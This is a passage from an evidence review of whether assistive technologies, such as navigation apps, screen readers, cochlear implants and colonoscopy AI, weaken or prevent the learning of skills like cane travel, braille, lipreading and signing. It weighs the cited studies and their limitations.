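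*Cognitive Mapping Without Vision* comes closer to an unaided test. Participants learned the layout of a floor from a map, then walked to places on the real floor without the map. But the task tested their memory of one layout, and the experimenter described the corridor junctions aloud so that differences in cane skill would not affect the results. Evidence on devices meant to train spatial skills is also weak. *Audio-motor and related audio-spatial interventions for spatial function*, a 2026 review, covers ten small studies, rates their evidence as low or very low certainty, and calls for longer follow-up.

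Surveys of the aids people carry are only indirect evidence about their skills. Deverell, Bhowmik and colleagues (2023), in *Self-reported use of technology by orientation and mobility clients*, surveyed 50 people in Australia and nine in Malaysia before the pandemic. Respondents named 108 apps they used for travel, but still relied on a cane, guide dog or human guide when they could not see hazards. Pivar also cites a survey of instructors in the same two countries, in which nearly half of the Australian instructors wanted better training in technology. The Dutch interviews covered how instructors choose and teach routes, but did not measure whether clients who use apps get worse at following them.

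### Less practice or more?

Apps could increase cane practice by encouraging more trips, since a person who goes out with a phone usually takes the cane as well. There is room for more trips, as Pivar cites a Danish study in which 63.1% of blind and low-vision people aged 16 to 64 chose where to go by how easy it was to get there, compared with 23.7% of people without disabilities. An interviewee in *Public transport challenges and technology-assisted accessibility for visually impaired elderly residents* (2026) imagined an AI that would find another bus home after a breakdown, and welcomed the idea of it "doing the thinking for me". Such a person might travel more but get less practice at solving problems along the way.

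Pivar's thesis describes how five blind volunteers actually use navigation technology. All five were comfortable traveling without assistance within 10 to 20 minutes of home, and one disliked having walks "mediated" by technology. A student rehearses the way to a new classroom before the semester starts. Another participant used to depend on mobility instructors for bus information but learned to find it with a phone after moving to a new city, which is a real gain in independence. Five volunteers cannot represent blind travelers in general, but their habits suggest that people keep practicing their skills near home and are more likely to practice less in unfamiliar places, where an app is most useful.

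Spoken directions can also compete with the sounds a traveler needs to hear. Almost everyone Zhao and colleagues interviewed wanted audio that leaves the ears open. One Dutch instructor thought signals from navigation devices could distract clients, while another saw promise in a wristband that gives directions by vibration.

Choi and colleagues drew out worries about dependence by playing participants an imagined conversation, set ten years ahead, in which a blind person visits a Paris museum accompanied only by an AI. One participant wondered whether people would still need white canes. Another asked what would happen if the connection failed. The researchers warn that heavy reliance could erode long-practiced strategies such as using smell or wind direction. But they had deliberately written dependence into the script, with lines such as "It will be better with me than your friend", so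 it is unsurprising that participants raised it.

Blind travellers probably won't lose much cane technique as long as they keep carrying a cane, and extra trips may improve it. They are more likely to lose the ability to orient themselves in unfamiliar places, because that is what apps do best.

### People who meet the app before the cane

Newly blind people are probably most at risk. Many of the Dutch instructors' clients arrive with little or no experience of finding their way by touch and sound. Taking up a cane can make the loss of sight feel more real, and it shows strangers that the person is blind. Some clients need psychological help before they are ready. One of Choi and colleagues' participants, who still has some sight, resisted the cane for a long time, believing they could manage without it. A phone or smart glasses attract less attention, so a newly blind person could use them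 to put off learning the cane. That person would then not acquire cane skills in the first place (non-acquisition), and would rely on a tool that cannot warn of a curb in time.

This is a guess, because nobody seems to have compared people who start with an app and people who start with a cane. Trials can easily miss people who start with an app. For example, all 21 participants in *InSight* (2026), a field study of a navigation app, already used a white cane as their main aid.

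Children may also be at risk, since they are still learning to travel. In *Empowering Independence*, a handout on using AI in mobility lessons, Blankenship recommends that students verify crossings and practice each route with an instructor before going alone. People of any age who cannot get training face a risk similar to that of newly blind people.

The Dutch instructors likewise consider apps most useful to people who already handle a cane well, have a guide dog or are good with technology, and to those with a clear mental map of the area, who can check the app's information. A guide dog steers its owner around obstacles that used to serve as landmarks, so the owner loses them. Instructors therefore teach clients to travel independently with a cane first, and to know a route by heart before walking it with a dog, whereas anyone can buy AI glasses without meeting an instructor.

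## Have screen readers displaced braille?

Nobody has reliable figures on whether braille reading is rising or falling in the United States, though people have worried for decades that talking computers would make braille disappear. Blind people do use screen readers, which speak the contents of a screen or send them to a braille display, for much of the reading they would otherwise do by touch. But many blind people who don't read braille lost their sight as adults and never learned it. If speech has displaced braille, it is probably more because people never learned braille than because they lost the skill.

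### What braille and speech each offer

A braille character, or cell, has up to six dots, in two columns of three, and fits under a fingertip. Fluent readers usually read contracted braille, in which one or two cells can replace a whole word or a common string of letters, such as "and" or "ing". Braille readers feel the spelling, punctuation and layout as they read. A synthetic voice pronounces "Clark" and "Clarke" the same way, so a listener who needs to know the spelling has to stop and have the name spelled out.

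Braille is also silent. In *Braille Is Beautiful, and Braille Is Literacy* (2026), Kirk Adams, a blind former head of the American Foundation for the Blind who learned braille in first grade, mentions using it to take notes in a meeting and read a speech. Both would be awkward with a voice talking in one ear. Hoekstra's *More Than Just a Reading System* (2026) describes braille labels on spice jars and reading books to a three-year-old daughter. An AI visual assistant can read a jar's printed label, but a braille label needs no battery or connection.

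Speech is much faster than braille. Lang, Hofer and Winter (2021), in *The Braille Reading Skills of German speaking Students and young Adults*, tested 119 braille readers aged 11 to 22 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The readers listened to texts at an average of 155 words a minute and read similar texts in braille at 59. The fastest braille reader reached 128. Speech also takes far less training, which matters most to someone who goes blind at 60.

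Many people use both braille and screen readers. Lang and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 819 braille readers in Germany and Switzerland, who mostly used digital braille and speech together. Almost all considered braille vitally important, but the survey would not have reached anyone who had given up braille.

### Where the 10% figure came from

The best-known account of a decline in braille reading is the National Federation of the Blind's *The Braille Literacy Crisis in America* (2009). The federation, a large membership organization of blind Americans, wrote that fewer than 10% of the 1.3 million legally blind people in the United States read braille, and that only about 10% of blind children were learning it. It estimated that 50 to 60% of blind children learned braille when its use was at its height, and dated the decline to 1963.

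In *How Many Braille Readers?*, Sheffield, D'Andrea and colleagues (2022) looked for the evidence behind such figures. They searched publications back to the early 20th century and found 95 that made specific statements about how many people read braille. Many cited no dependable source. Every citation since the 1970s led back to either a 1979 report by the National Library Service, which supplies braille and audio books, or the American Printing House for the Blind's registration data on blind students. Neither was suitable for estimating a national literacy rate. They concluded that no current data measure the rate or show whether it is rising or falling.

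Estimates of braille literacy vary widely depending on who is counted. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Why We Should Question What We Have Been Led to Believe* (2022) notes that researchers have no single definition of visual impairment or of braille literacy. The National Federation of the Blind took its adult figure from a 1996 estimate that fewer than 10% of legally blind people read braille, but the same estimate said the share could be as high as 40% among people who were "functionally blind". Many legally blind people have some useful sight and may read print. In the federation's survey of 500 people who had been in contact with it, 59% read braille, which probably reflects its long campaign for braille.

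The rate of braille reading can fall even if nobody stops reading braille. The federation mentions a rise in the number of blind children with additional disabilities who do not read at all. If 500 of 1,000 blind children read braille, and another 1,000 who cannot read in any form join the register, the rate drops from 50% to 25% even though there are still 500 braille readers.

The old figure is still cited despite criticism of its sources. *The sound of reading*, a 2020 article about turning letters into sounds, puts braille literacy at "about 10% and declining". Falling demand for printed braille books, which Lang and colleagues mention as a concern, is also weak evidence because people can read braille on electronic devices instead.

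Reported braille use has risen in surveys of screen reader users by WebAIM, a web accessibility group. *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* shows that 38% of disabled respondents used braille output with their screen reader in the winter of 2023–24, up from 33.3% in 2017 and 27.7% in 2012. Respondents volunteered online, so the increase may come from a change in who responded. Most of them still read mainly by speech. In 2019, 71.3% relied only on audio and 3.9% mainly on braille, although WebAIM forgot to offer an option for people who combined the two. *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from the summer of 2026, reports that 60.1% of respondents used AI to generate image descriptions but gives no figure for braille, so the series cannot show whether braille use changed as AI tools spread.

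More data are coming from a global survey, part of a braille campaign that the World Blind Union (WBU) and ICEVI, an international council on the education of blind people, launched in January 2026. *Lighting 217 Candles for Louis Braille*, a notice about the campaign, lists the number and profile of braille users among the things the survey should establish. According to the DAISY Consortium's *ICEVI WBU Global Braille Survey*, any adult with a visual impairment can respond, as can parents, teachers and transcribers. The survey can reveal a lot about how people learn and use braille, but people who care about braille are more likely to respond, so it is unlikely to produce a reliable rate of braille use.

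Teachers and blind people's organizations both warned in the later 20th century that a shrinking share of blind children was learning braille, so a decline is plausible. The size of any decline is unknown, and so is the direction of the trend today.

### Who reads braille well

The most detailed recent evidence is in *Factors Associated with Proficient Braille Skills* (McDonnall, Steverson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 449 legally blind adults, 264 of them totally blind, in the United States and Canada in 2021 and 2022. They counted respondents as proficient if they described themselves as fluent in contracted braille.

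Proficiency varied greatly with the age at which sight loss began. Among people who had serious difficulty seeing before the age of five, 73.5% were proficient, compared with 11.5% of those whose difficulty began at 19 or later. The odds of proficiency, meaning the number of proficient people divided by the number who are not, were about 2.8 in the first group and 0.13 in the second. After adjustment for current age, sex, remaining sight, other disabilities, technology skill and employment, the odds for the 19-or-later group were 0.06 times the odds for the under-five group. For people whose sight loss began between 5 and 18, the ratio was 0.32. Remaining sight mattered about as much. Legally blind people with some useful vision had 0.05 times the odds of totally blind people.

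Younger adults were also more likely to be proficient.

| Age | Proficient, all 449 | Proficient, 264 totally blind |
|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 82.3% | 92.7% |
| 31–40 | 67.2% | 79.7% |
| 41–50 | 47.2% | 61.9% |
| 51–60 | 39.2% | 55.6% |
| 61 or over | 59.6% | 75.0% |

In this sample, the people who grew up with screen readers read braille best, whereas they should read it worst if screen readers had simply displaced it. McDonnall and colleagues suggest that 1990s laws requiring braille instruction and the spread of electronic braille devices in the early 2000s may explain this. The rise after 60 may reflect who is still in the workforce at that age.

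People who rated themselves as better with technology were more likely to be proficient in braille. Respondents rated their skill from 1 to 10 on each device or program they used, and each extra point in their average multiplied the odds of proficiency by 1.51. A three-point difference multiplied them by 3.43. McDonnall and colleagues are unsure why. Braille readers are more likely to use braille devices, and teaching themselves to use these devices may make them more confident with technology.

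Both findings count against the simple claim that technology replaces braille, but the sample limits how widely they apply. All participants used assistive technology and either had a job or were looking for one. The researchers recruited them largely online and through organizations of blind people. Displacement would be easiest to find among people who never learned braille, get by with a talking phone and have stopped looking for work, but they could not take part. Blind teenagers who learn only to listen would also have been too young.

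### Other reasons people don't learn braille

Late blindness probably accounts for much of the low rate among adults, because sight loss is far more common in old age than in childhood. A person who has read print for 50 years has to learn a new code by touch. McDonnall and colleagues cite research in which older learners lacked equipment and support and met with negative attitudes toward braille from professionals. In a 1993 study they describe, lessons were so infrequent that learning took a very long time, and the researcher thought this might lead people to abandon braille for audio. In a case like that, speech does contribute to people not learning braille, but better teaching might have prevented that.

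Children who have some sight face a different obstacle, which is that schools have traditionally steered them toward print. They make up about 85% of blind children, according to the National Federation of the Blind. The federation describes a family whose school district said their daughter didn't need braille because she could read print that was 72 points (about an inch high) or larger. An advocacy organization chose this example, so it doesn't show how common such decisions are. But a child whose sight is getting worse may have to start braille late if she relies on print.

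There may also be too few teachers. The federation cites a 2003 count of about 6,700 full-time teachers for 93,600 blind students, or roughly 14 students each, and some of those teachers were not fluent in braille. In mainstream schools, a specialist often travels between pupils, many of whom get only two or three hours of braille instruction a week, while their sighted classmates see print all day. *Quality of life for braille users* (Rose, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no standard braille curriculum, so children often follow an adapted version of their sighted classmates' reading program.

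If the number of braille readers began to fall in 1963, as the federation says, screen readers cannot have started the decline, because personal computers did not yet exist, but they could have prolonged it. In a 2001 survey that the federation cites, assistive technology took up an average of 35% of teaching time with students in grades 7 to 10. Proficiency with technology was chosen as a main goal for lessons by 42% of respondents, and fluent braille by 18%. Technology may therefore have crowded out braille lessons even where teachers meant it only as a supplement. But some of the students may already have read braille well, and some of the technology may have been braille devices.

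### Braille and employment

Advocates often argue that braille helps people find work. In the 2025 survey, McDonnall and colleagues found that the odds of being proficient in braille were 1.93 times as high for employed people as for unemployed people, after adjusting for the other factors. Among totally blind people, the ratio was 3.92. If half of unemployed people were proficient, a ratio of 1.93 would mean that about 66% of employed people were, and a ratio of 3.92 would mean about 80%.

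These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the whole sample runs from 1.01 to 3.72, which barely excludes 1, the value that would mean no association. For totally blind people it runs from 1.55 to 9.95, partly because only about 50 of them were unemployed. The two intervals overlap heavily, so the survey does not firmly establish that braille matters more to people with no sight, although that would make sense.

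Braille may help people get jobs by making them better at taking notes, editing documents or checking figures. But a job may also improve someone's braille through daily practice, and some employers pay for expensive braille devices. Determined parents or a good school could help someone both become fluent in braille and build a career. The survey measured braille and employment at the same time, during the pandemic, when some people were only temporarily out of work. It also excluded people who had given up looking for work, so if poor braille discourages people from looking, the survey missed those most affected.

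Earlier studies found similar associations and have similar problems. The NRTC, a research center on blindness at Mississippi State University, summarizes five studies, including this one, and judges their support for a link "not strong". The oldest and best known is a 1996 study by Ruby Ryles of 74 people who had been legally blind from birth. Of those who learned to read mainly in braille, 56% had jobs, compared with 23% of those who learned mainly in print. Adams notes that people have since turned this into a claim that 90% of employed blind adults read braille, which Ryles did not find. Ryles compared braille readers with print readers, so her result may be a reason to teach braille to children with low vision, but it is not evidence about people who rely on speech.

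### Spelling and comprehension

Studies of spelling bear more directly on whether listening weakens a skill. *Spelling performance of visually impaired adults* (Papadopoulos, Arvaniti and colleagues, 2009) found that blind adults who often used braille seemed to spell better than those who relied on other media. In the National Federation of the Blind's *A Question for Our Readers*, a blind writer asks how anyone who mainly listens is supposed to learn to spell. One reply, in the Federation's *Answering the Spelling Conundrum*, is to ask a phone's voice assistant to spell unfamiliar words, but the article calls this "only a crutch" unless the listener keeps a list of the words and learns them.

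Lang and colleagues gave 83 of their young braille readers a standard German spelling test on which sighted students average 50. The braille readers averaged 48.3, which was not significantly different. Those who used speech in more everyday reading and writing situations spelled worse (a correlation of −0.28) and read braille less fluently (−0.23). Lang and colleagues suspect that excessive use of speech does harm, but both correlations are weak, and they tested each student only once, so they could not tell which came first. Students who find braille slow and spelling hard may choose to listen instead.

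Experience with braille was more strongly related to fluency. Years of braille use and the age at which lessons began together explained 28% of the variation in students' scores on a test of reading aloud. Each year's delay in starting lessons was associated with about 1.6 fewer words read correctly per minute.

Comprehension is easier to study, because the same person can read and listen. Students in Lang and colleagues' study scored 23.2 out of 32 on questions about texts they had read and 21.5 on texts they had heard. In *The impact of presentation mode and technology on reading comprehension*, 34 blind people answered questions about scientific passages in four formats. They scored about 71% with paper braille, 70% with a braille display, 62% with recordings by a human voice actor and 61% with a screen reader. The two audio scores were close, so the synthetic voice was probably not the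 main problem. Sighted participants also scored about five points higher with print than with recordings.

These comparisons avoid the selection effect in the spelling studies because they compare each person's braille reading with their own listening. They show that people who already read braille understand difficult material somewhat better by touch, but take much longer. To show that years of listening make people worse at reading, researchers would instead have to test braille readers before they switched to speech and again, in braille, some years later.

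### Braille on a computer

A screen reader can produce braille through a refreshable braille display, so screen readers and braille are not really rivals. The display has a row of cells, often 20 or 40 and sometimes as many as 80. *LidSonic V2.0* describes how round-tipped pins rise through holes in a flat surface to form each character. The screen reader translates the text into braille, and the display raises the matching pins. When the user presses a key to move on, the pins change to form the next piece of text. According to *TouchScope*, the cells have eight dots instead of six, and the extra row can mark a capital letter, among other things.

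Computers give braille readers access to far more text than paper did. They can read an email or a new book immediately, whereas schools used to wait for bulky embossed copies. McDonnall, Sessler-Trinkowsky and Steverson surveyed 304 blind workers for *Use of Braille in the Workplace by People Who are Blind* (2024). The NRTC reports that 66.1% of them used braille at work and 52.6% used a braille display or notetaker. A person reading on a braille display is practicing braille and using a screen reader at the same time.

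Price keeps many people from doing so. Adams says 20-cell displays cost hundreds of dollars and most 40-cell ones cost several thousand, while speech is free on most phones. The displays' tiny pins also stick, wear out and collect dust, and repairs can be slow and expensive.

A braille display is a fallback for only some failures. It can take over when a room is too noisy for speech or when the synthetic voice stops working. But it usually gets its text from the same phone or computer as the voice, so a flat battery or a crash there can disable both at once, which is a common-cause failure. The reader can still use paper and labels if somebody has already put braille on them.

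## What happens to lipreading and signing after a cochlear implant?

When a cochlear implant stops working, its user can fall back on lipreading, sign language or any remaining natural hearing, though the implant surgery often destroys natural hearing. Adults who lipread well before they get an implant seem to keep the skill for years, while children who get one early seem to develop less of it. Specialists still disagree about whether deaf children with implants should also learn to sign, which would give them a language that works without the device.

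### How the implant works

Hair cells in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, turn vibrations into nerve signals. A hearing aid makes sound louder, which helps little if too few of these cells work. A cochlear implant bypasses them. A processor, usually worn behind the ear, picks up sound through a microphone, splits it into frequency bands and encodes it. A coil held against the scalp by a magnet transmits the code and power through the skin to a receiver. The receiver sends electrical pulses to a thin string of electrodes inside the cochlea. The deeper an electrode sits in the spiral, the lower the pitch the person hears.

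The implanted part normally has no power source of its own, so it provides no sound when the processor has a flat battery, is lost or has been taken off. The other ear may still help. In *Reduced Visual-Cortex Reorganization Before and After Cochlear Implantation*, Weglage, Layer and colleagues (2025) followed 17 adults through implantation. In the other ear, 13 wore a hearing aid, two already had an implant and two had no device.

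Even a working implant gives a crude version of speech. Its electrodes, at most 22, replace about 16,000 hair cells (Pimperton, Ralph-Lewis and MacSweeney, *Speechreading in Deaf Adults with Cochlear Implants*, 2017), and background noise makes the signal much harder to understand. The adults in Weglage and colleagues' study recognized between 10% and 80% of one-syllable words by ear six months after their implants were switched on. Most implant users therefore have good reason to keep lipreading.

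### Natural hearing that surgery can destroy

Many people who qualify for an implant still have some natural hearing, mostly for low-pitched sounds. Pushing electrodes into the cochlea can damage this hearing immediately, and scar tissue can reduce it further over the following months. Surgeons try to limit the harm with thinner electrodes, slower insertion and steroids.

In *Hearing Preservation Rates After Cochlear Implantation Using Soft Surgery Techniques*, Huang and Lunos (2026) examined 316 ears of adults who had surgery at one American center between 2010 and 2020. They scored each ear by the percentage of its remaining hearing that survived. If the faintest sound a person could detect averaged 80 decibels before surgery and 95 afterwards, on equipment that goes up to 110, that person lost 15 of a possible 30 decibels, for a score of 50%. Only 6.3% of ears kept more than three-quarters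 of their hearing, 32% kept between a quarter and three-quarters, and 61.7% kept a quarter or less. The number of ears with no measurable hearing rose from 12 before surgery to 110 afterwards, so at least 98 ears lost all their measurable hearing.

Other surgeons report better results. Huang and Lunos note that in newer studies the share of ears keeping more than a quarter of their hearing ranges from 36% to 90%, partly because patients and definitions of success differ between studies. Baumann, Weissgerber and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the implant maker MED-EL, analyzed records from four German clinics in *Functional hearing and low frequency hearing preservation after cochlear implant surgery*. Of the 83 ears that had useful low-frequency hearing before the operation and were tested six to 12 months later, 36 (43.4%) still had it. The figure for two to three years after surgery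 is 84.2%, but only 19 ears were tested that late, so the rise doesn't mean that lost hearing came back. In *Longitudinal study of hearing preservation and electrocochleography after cochlear implantation in adults*, 13 of 17 patients lost all their remaining hearing within a year.

The hearing that surgery destroys was often a poor fallback. Baumann and colleagues counted hearing as useful if the person could detect low tones quieter than 80 decibels, but ordinary conversation is only about 60 decibels. Someone close to that limit could not follow a conversation without a hearing aid, although they might notice a truck or a slammed door. Losing this hearing matters more to people who hear better before surgery, and clinics now offer implants to more of them because implant results have improved.

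### How far lipreading can replace sound

Many speech sounds, such as "t" and "d", look the same on the lips, so a lipreader has to tell "beat" from "bead" by the length of the vowel. Pimperton and colleagues showed people 123 silent videos of a woman saying a single common word, such as the name of an animal, a piece of clothing or a color. Participants could watch each video only once before typing the word they thought they had seen. Among 61 hearing people, 77% recognized "rabbit". Nobody, hearing or deaf, recognized "milk" or "duck".

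Two other studies give comparable scores. *Audiovisual spoken word training can promote or impede auditory-only perceptual learning* (Bernstein, Eberhardt and Auer, 2014) tested adults who had been deaf since early life and had mostly received implants as adults. *Evidence of visual crossmodal reorganization positively relates to speech outcomes* (Paul, Bajin and colleagues, 2022) tested 15 implant users, most of whom had lost their hearing after learning to speak.

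| Study | Silent test | Implant users | Hearing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | Words in sentences | 39.4% | 8.1% |
| Pimperton and colleagues | Single words | 33% | 20% |
| Paul and colleagues | Single words, after studying a word list | 31.7% | 24.2% (difference not significant) |

Implant users tend to lipread better than hearing people, but in all three studies they missed most of the words. In a real conversation, the topic narrows down what the other person might be saying, but people also talk fast, turn away or wear masks. Lipreading alone would get most implant users through a simple exchange in a shop, but probably not through a medical appointment.

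### Adults who could already lipread

The best evidence on whether an implant weakens lipreading comes from *Evidence that cochlear-implanted deaf patients are better multisensory integrators* (Rouger, Lagleyre and colleagues, 2007), which compared 97 adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak with 163 hearing adults. Participants watched silent videos of two-syllable words and repeated what they thought the speaker had said. The deaf adults took the test before implantation, when the implant was switched on, and in the years afterwards. The deaf adults became much better at recognizing words by ear in the first year, but they were still much better lipreaders than the hearing group several years later.

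This design is stronger than any in the research on satellite navigation. Rouger and colleagues tested the patients before and after they received implants, using silent video, which an implant cannot help with. But the study had no comparison group of similar deaf adults without implants. Those adults' lipreading might have kept improving, in which case the implant would have held back the patients' lipreading without making it worse.

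Later studies are smaller and less consistent. Weglage and colleagues tested how well 17 patients could lipread 21 words without sound. The patients did better than 17 hearing people of similar age, both before implantation and six months after. Paul and colleagues found no significant advantage for implant users, but those who had used an implant for longer lipread better (a correlation of 0.55), the opposite of what skill loss would produce. Age may explain that correlation. The two youngest participants, aged 18 and 25, had used implants for about 15 and 20 years, longer than most of the others, and lipreading gets worse in old age.

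In the review *Lip-Reading*, Battista, Collesei and colleagues (2025) report that older people lipread less well, even though failing hearing gives them more need to, perhaps because working memory and mental speed decline. Patients in Huang and Lunos's study were, on average, 57.7 years old at their first implant. Many people that age will become worse lipreaders over the next 20 years even if the implant has no effect, so without a comparison group, researchers could easily mistake the effects of aging for an effect of the implant.

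Adults probably keep their lipreading because they keep using it. The implant gives them part of the speech signal and the speaker's face gives them another part. Rouger and colleagues found that implant users were better than hearing people at combining the two. So these results do not show that lipreading survives disuse, and they may not apply to a tool that makes watching the face unnecessary, such as glasses that show a deaf person accurate live captions.

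### Children who get an implant early

A child born deaf has no lipreading skill to keep, and may develop less of it after an early implant. Pimperton and colleagues tested 15 adults, most in their early twenties, who had been born profoundly deaf and had received implants between the ages of two and 19. On average they recognized 40.8 of the 123 silent words, compared with 24.2 for 15 hearing adults of similar age and education. But those who had received their implants earlier tended to recognize fewer words. Age at implantation had a correlation of 0.61 with lipreading score and explained 30% of the variation in scores beyond what age and education explained.

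Practice is probably the reason. A child who gets an implant at 12 has spent 12 years depending on faces to understand speech, while a child who gets one at two can soon rely on hearing as well. Research on children is consistent with this explanation. Pimperton and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Bergeson, Pisoni and Davis, who followed children before and after implantation. Children who received an implant before about four and a half understood sentences better by ear than those who received one later, but worse by sight. In another study, 31 ten-year-olds with implants were no better than 31 hearing children at lipreading nonsense syllables.

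The finding in adults is fragile. With 15 people, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.29 to 0.84. Pimperton and colleagues had no measurements of how well participants heard through their implants, so they could not check whether the weaker lipreaders heard best. There could also be a selection effect, because children who were managing well by lipreading may have seemed to need surgery less urgently and so received their implants later.

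If the pattern is real, it is closer to never learning a skill than to losing one, although these adults did learn to lipread to some degree. The difference matters when a device fails. An adult who went deaf at 40 and got an implant at 50 has ten years of lipreading to draw on. Someone who has heard through an implant since the age of two may have to get better at lipreading quickly, and researchers disagree about whether people can. In a study by Rouger and colleagues, eight patients who had suddenly gone deaf less than a year before implantation already lipread better than hearing people, which suggests fast learning. The Swedish psychologist Jerker Rönnberg, however, had concluded from earlier studies that depending on lipreading every day is not enough to make an adult good at it.

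Today's children receive implants younger than most of the adults in this study did, so as adults they may have less lipreading skill to fall back on. This isn't a reason to delay surgery, because early implantation gives them better hearing for speech, which is more useful almost every day than better lipreading.

### The dispute over sign language

Sign language works even when the implant's processor doesn't, and unlike lipreading, it can carry a full conversation. About 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, according to Lillo-Martin, Chen Pichler and Gale (2025) in *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families*, and few of those parents can sign when the child is born. They have to decide quickly whether to learn, and they get conflicting advice.

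People who advise against signing fear that it will slow down spoken language by taking time away from listening. Some researchers also think that early exposure to a visual language leads the brain to use its hearing areas for vision, leaving less capacity for sound once the child has an implant. The best-known evidence is a 2017 study by Ann Geers and colleagues of children who received implants by the age of 38 months. After three years with the implant, the 35 children who used only spoken language recognized speech better and spoke more intelligibly than the 62 whose families also signed.

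Nematova, Zinszer and colleagues (2024) review this and other research in *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* (ASL is American Sign Language). They point out that the 2017 study counted many things as sign exposure, including baby signs and signs used to support spoken English, and did not measure how well the children knew ASL. A child with good sign language and ordinary speech would have appeared only as having ordinary speech. The comparison also leaves cause and effect unclear, because parents whose child is struggling to speak have more reason to start or continue signing.

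Other studies in the same review found benefits. In one, 66 children taught through both speech and sign understood more spoken words than 81 taught through speech alone, but only among those who received an implant before age five. Nematova and colleagues tested how well 18 implant users aged 18 to 24 could tell similar English speech sounds apart. Those who received implants earlier did better, but the age at which they first encountered ASL made no detectable difference. A study of 18 people could easily miss a moderate effect. All 18 had also encountered sign language at some age, so the study compares early signers with late ones and can't show how either group differs from people who never signed.

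The theory that vision takes over the brain's hearing areas at the expense of sound has also lost support. If it were right, implant users whose hearing areas respond strongly to faces should understand speech poorly. Paul and colleagues found that these users tended to understand speech better, although none of their participants reported having used sign language.

Supporters of signing worry instead that a child will hear too little to learn spoken language fully and will have no other language either. In *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents*, Humphries, Mathur and colleagues (2024) criticize the common practice of starting with speech alone and introducing sign language only once the child has fallen seriously behind. They argue that by then the child has missed the years when the brain learns language most easily, with lasting effects on memory, reasoning and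 reading. They compare sign language to a "cognitive seat belt". Their article is advocacy, and much of its evidence consists of associations, but the risk it describes is real. Lillo-Martin and colleagues cite a study in which only about half of the deaf children reached a spoken-language score that about 84% of hearing children would reach. Nobody can yet reliably predict which children will do well.

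Some hearing parents can learn to sign fast enough to be of use, despite the objection that this is impractical. Lillo-Martin and colleagues followed three children with implants in both ears whose hearing parents began learning ASL when the children were infants. All three developed well in both ASL and English, and their general mental development was normal for their age. The result may not hold for most families, because these were motivated and a deaf specialist gave them one-to-one lessons during the study.

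On present evidence, the case for signing is stronger than the case against it. Some studies found poorer speech among signing children, but they cannot show that signing was the cause, and a child whose speech develops more slowly is much better off than one without a full language. The evidence that signing improves speech is also weak. Even if it doesn't, sign language is a useful fallback when the implant is unavailable, provided there are other people who can sign.

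Some people end up relying on signing permanently. *Time course from cochlear implant surgery to non-use for congenitally deaf recipients* (Killan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 people who were born deaf, received implants as children at least ten years earlier and later stopped using them. They had used the implant for a median of 8.5 years, and all of them communicated mainly through sign or gesture. They may have signed because the implant had never worked well for them. Thirteen had received it at the age of three or later, and five had additional needs such as learning difficulties or physical disabilities. This explanation is at least as likely as the one opponents of signing could argue for, that signing gave the children less reason to persevere with the implant. Killan and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but all 17 had another way to communicate when they stopped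 using the device.

### When the implant itself fails

A broken processor can be swapped without surgery if the manufacturer still supports the model, but a fault in the implanted part means another operation. *The experience of device failure after cochlear implantation* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed all 1,431 implants put in at a hospital in Seoul between 2000 and May 2017. Twenty-seven of them (1.9%) failed and had to be replaced, on average about three years after the first operation. Other hospitals have reported failure rates between 1.6% and 4.8%.

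One model, the N5, failed much more often than the average. It failed in 13 of the 114 patients who received it (11.4%), compared with 14 failures among the other 1,317 implants (1.1%). A second implant is a good safeguard against independent faults, but if both implants are the same faulty model, one design flaw could make both fail, which would be a common-cause failure. One of the Seoul patients had to have the implants in both ears replaced.

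Users often get no warning that an implant is about to fail. In 13 of the 27 cases there was no sign of trouble. In ten others the sound had been cutting in and out during the three months before the failure, and in the remaining four the device gave abnormal electrical readings. Once doctors recognized the failure, patients waited an average of 33.5 days for the new operation, and with a standard deviation of 26.7 days, some must have waited much longer.

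Hearing also doesn't return on the day of surgery, because the wound has to heal before clinicians switch the implant on. One child in Lillo-Martin and colleagues' study had surgery at 19 months old and could first use her implants at 20 months. If a replacement takes equally long, a typical patient would go about two months without hearing through that ear. The Seoul patients did recover their hearing. On a scale from 0 to 7, where 5 means understanding common phrases without lipreading, they averaged 5.2 before the second operation and 5.8 three years after it.

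Kim and colleagues worked from medical records, which contain hearing scores but not patients' accounts of how they managed at work, school or home during the wait. Asking patients about this, testing their lipreading during the wait and finding out who could sign would show what they could fall back on when an implant failed after years of use. Adults who had once relied on lipreading would probably do best. But 21 of the 27 failures were in people who had gone deaf before they learned to speak, most of them still children. A young child in this group who hasn't learned to sign could spend those weeks with almost no language they can fully understand.

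## Do people do worse without an aid after they have used it?

In several experiments, people who had practiced with an AI chatbot later scored lower without it than people who had never had it, but in others they scored higher. Parents and therapists once worried that children who used communication devices, an older assistive technology, would stop trying to speak, but research has mostly not supported this. One hypothesis is that an aid does harm when it replaces practice, but not when it adds practice or makes a new activity possible. This explains many of the results but not all. Nobody appears to have tested how disabled people perform without AI after a period of using it.

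### Doctors who used AI on some days

The best-known evidence that AI weakens an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such software at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The centers then used it on some dates but not others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

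In the three months before they got the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

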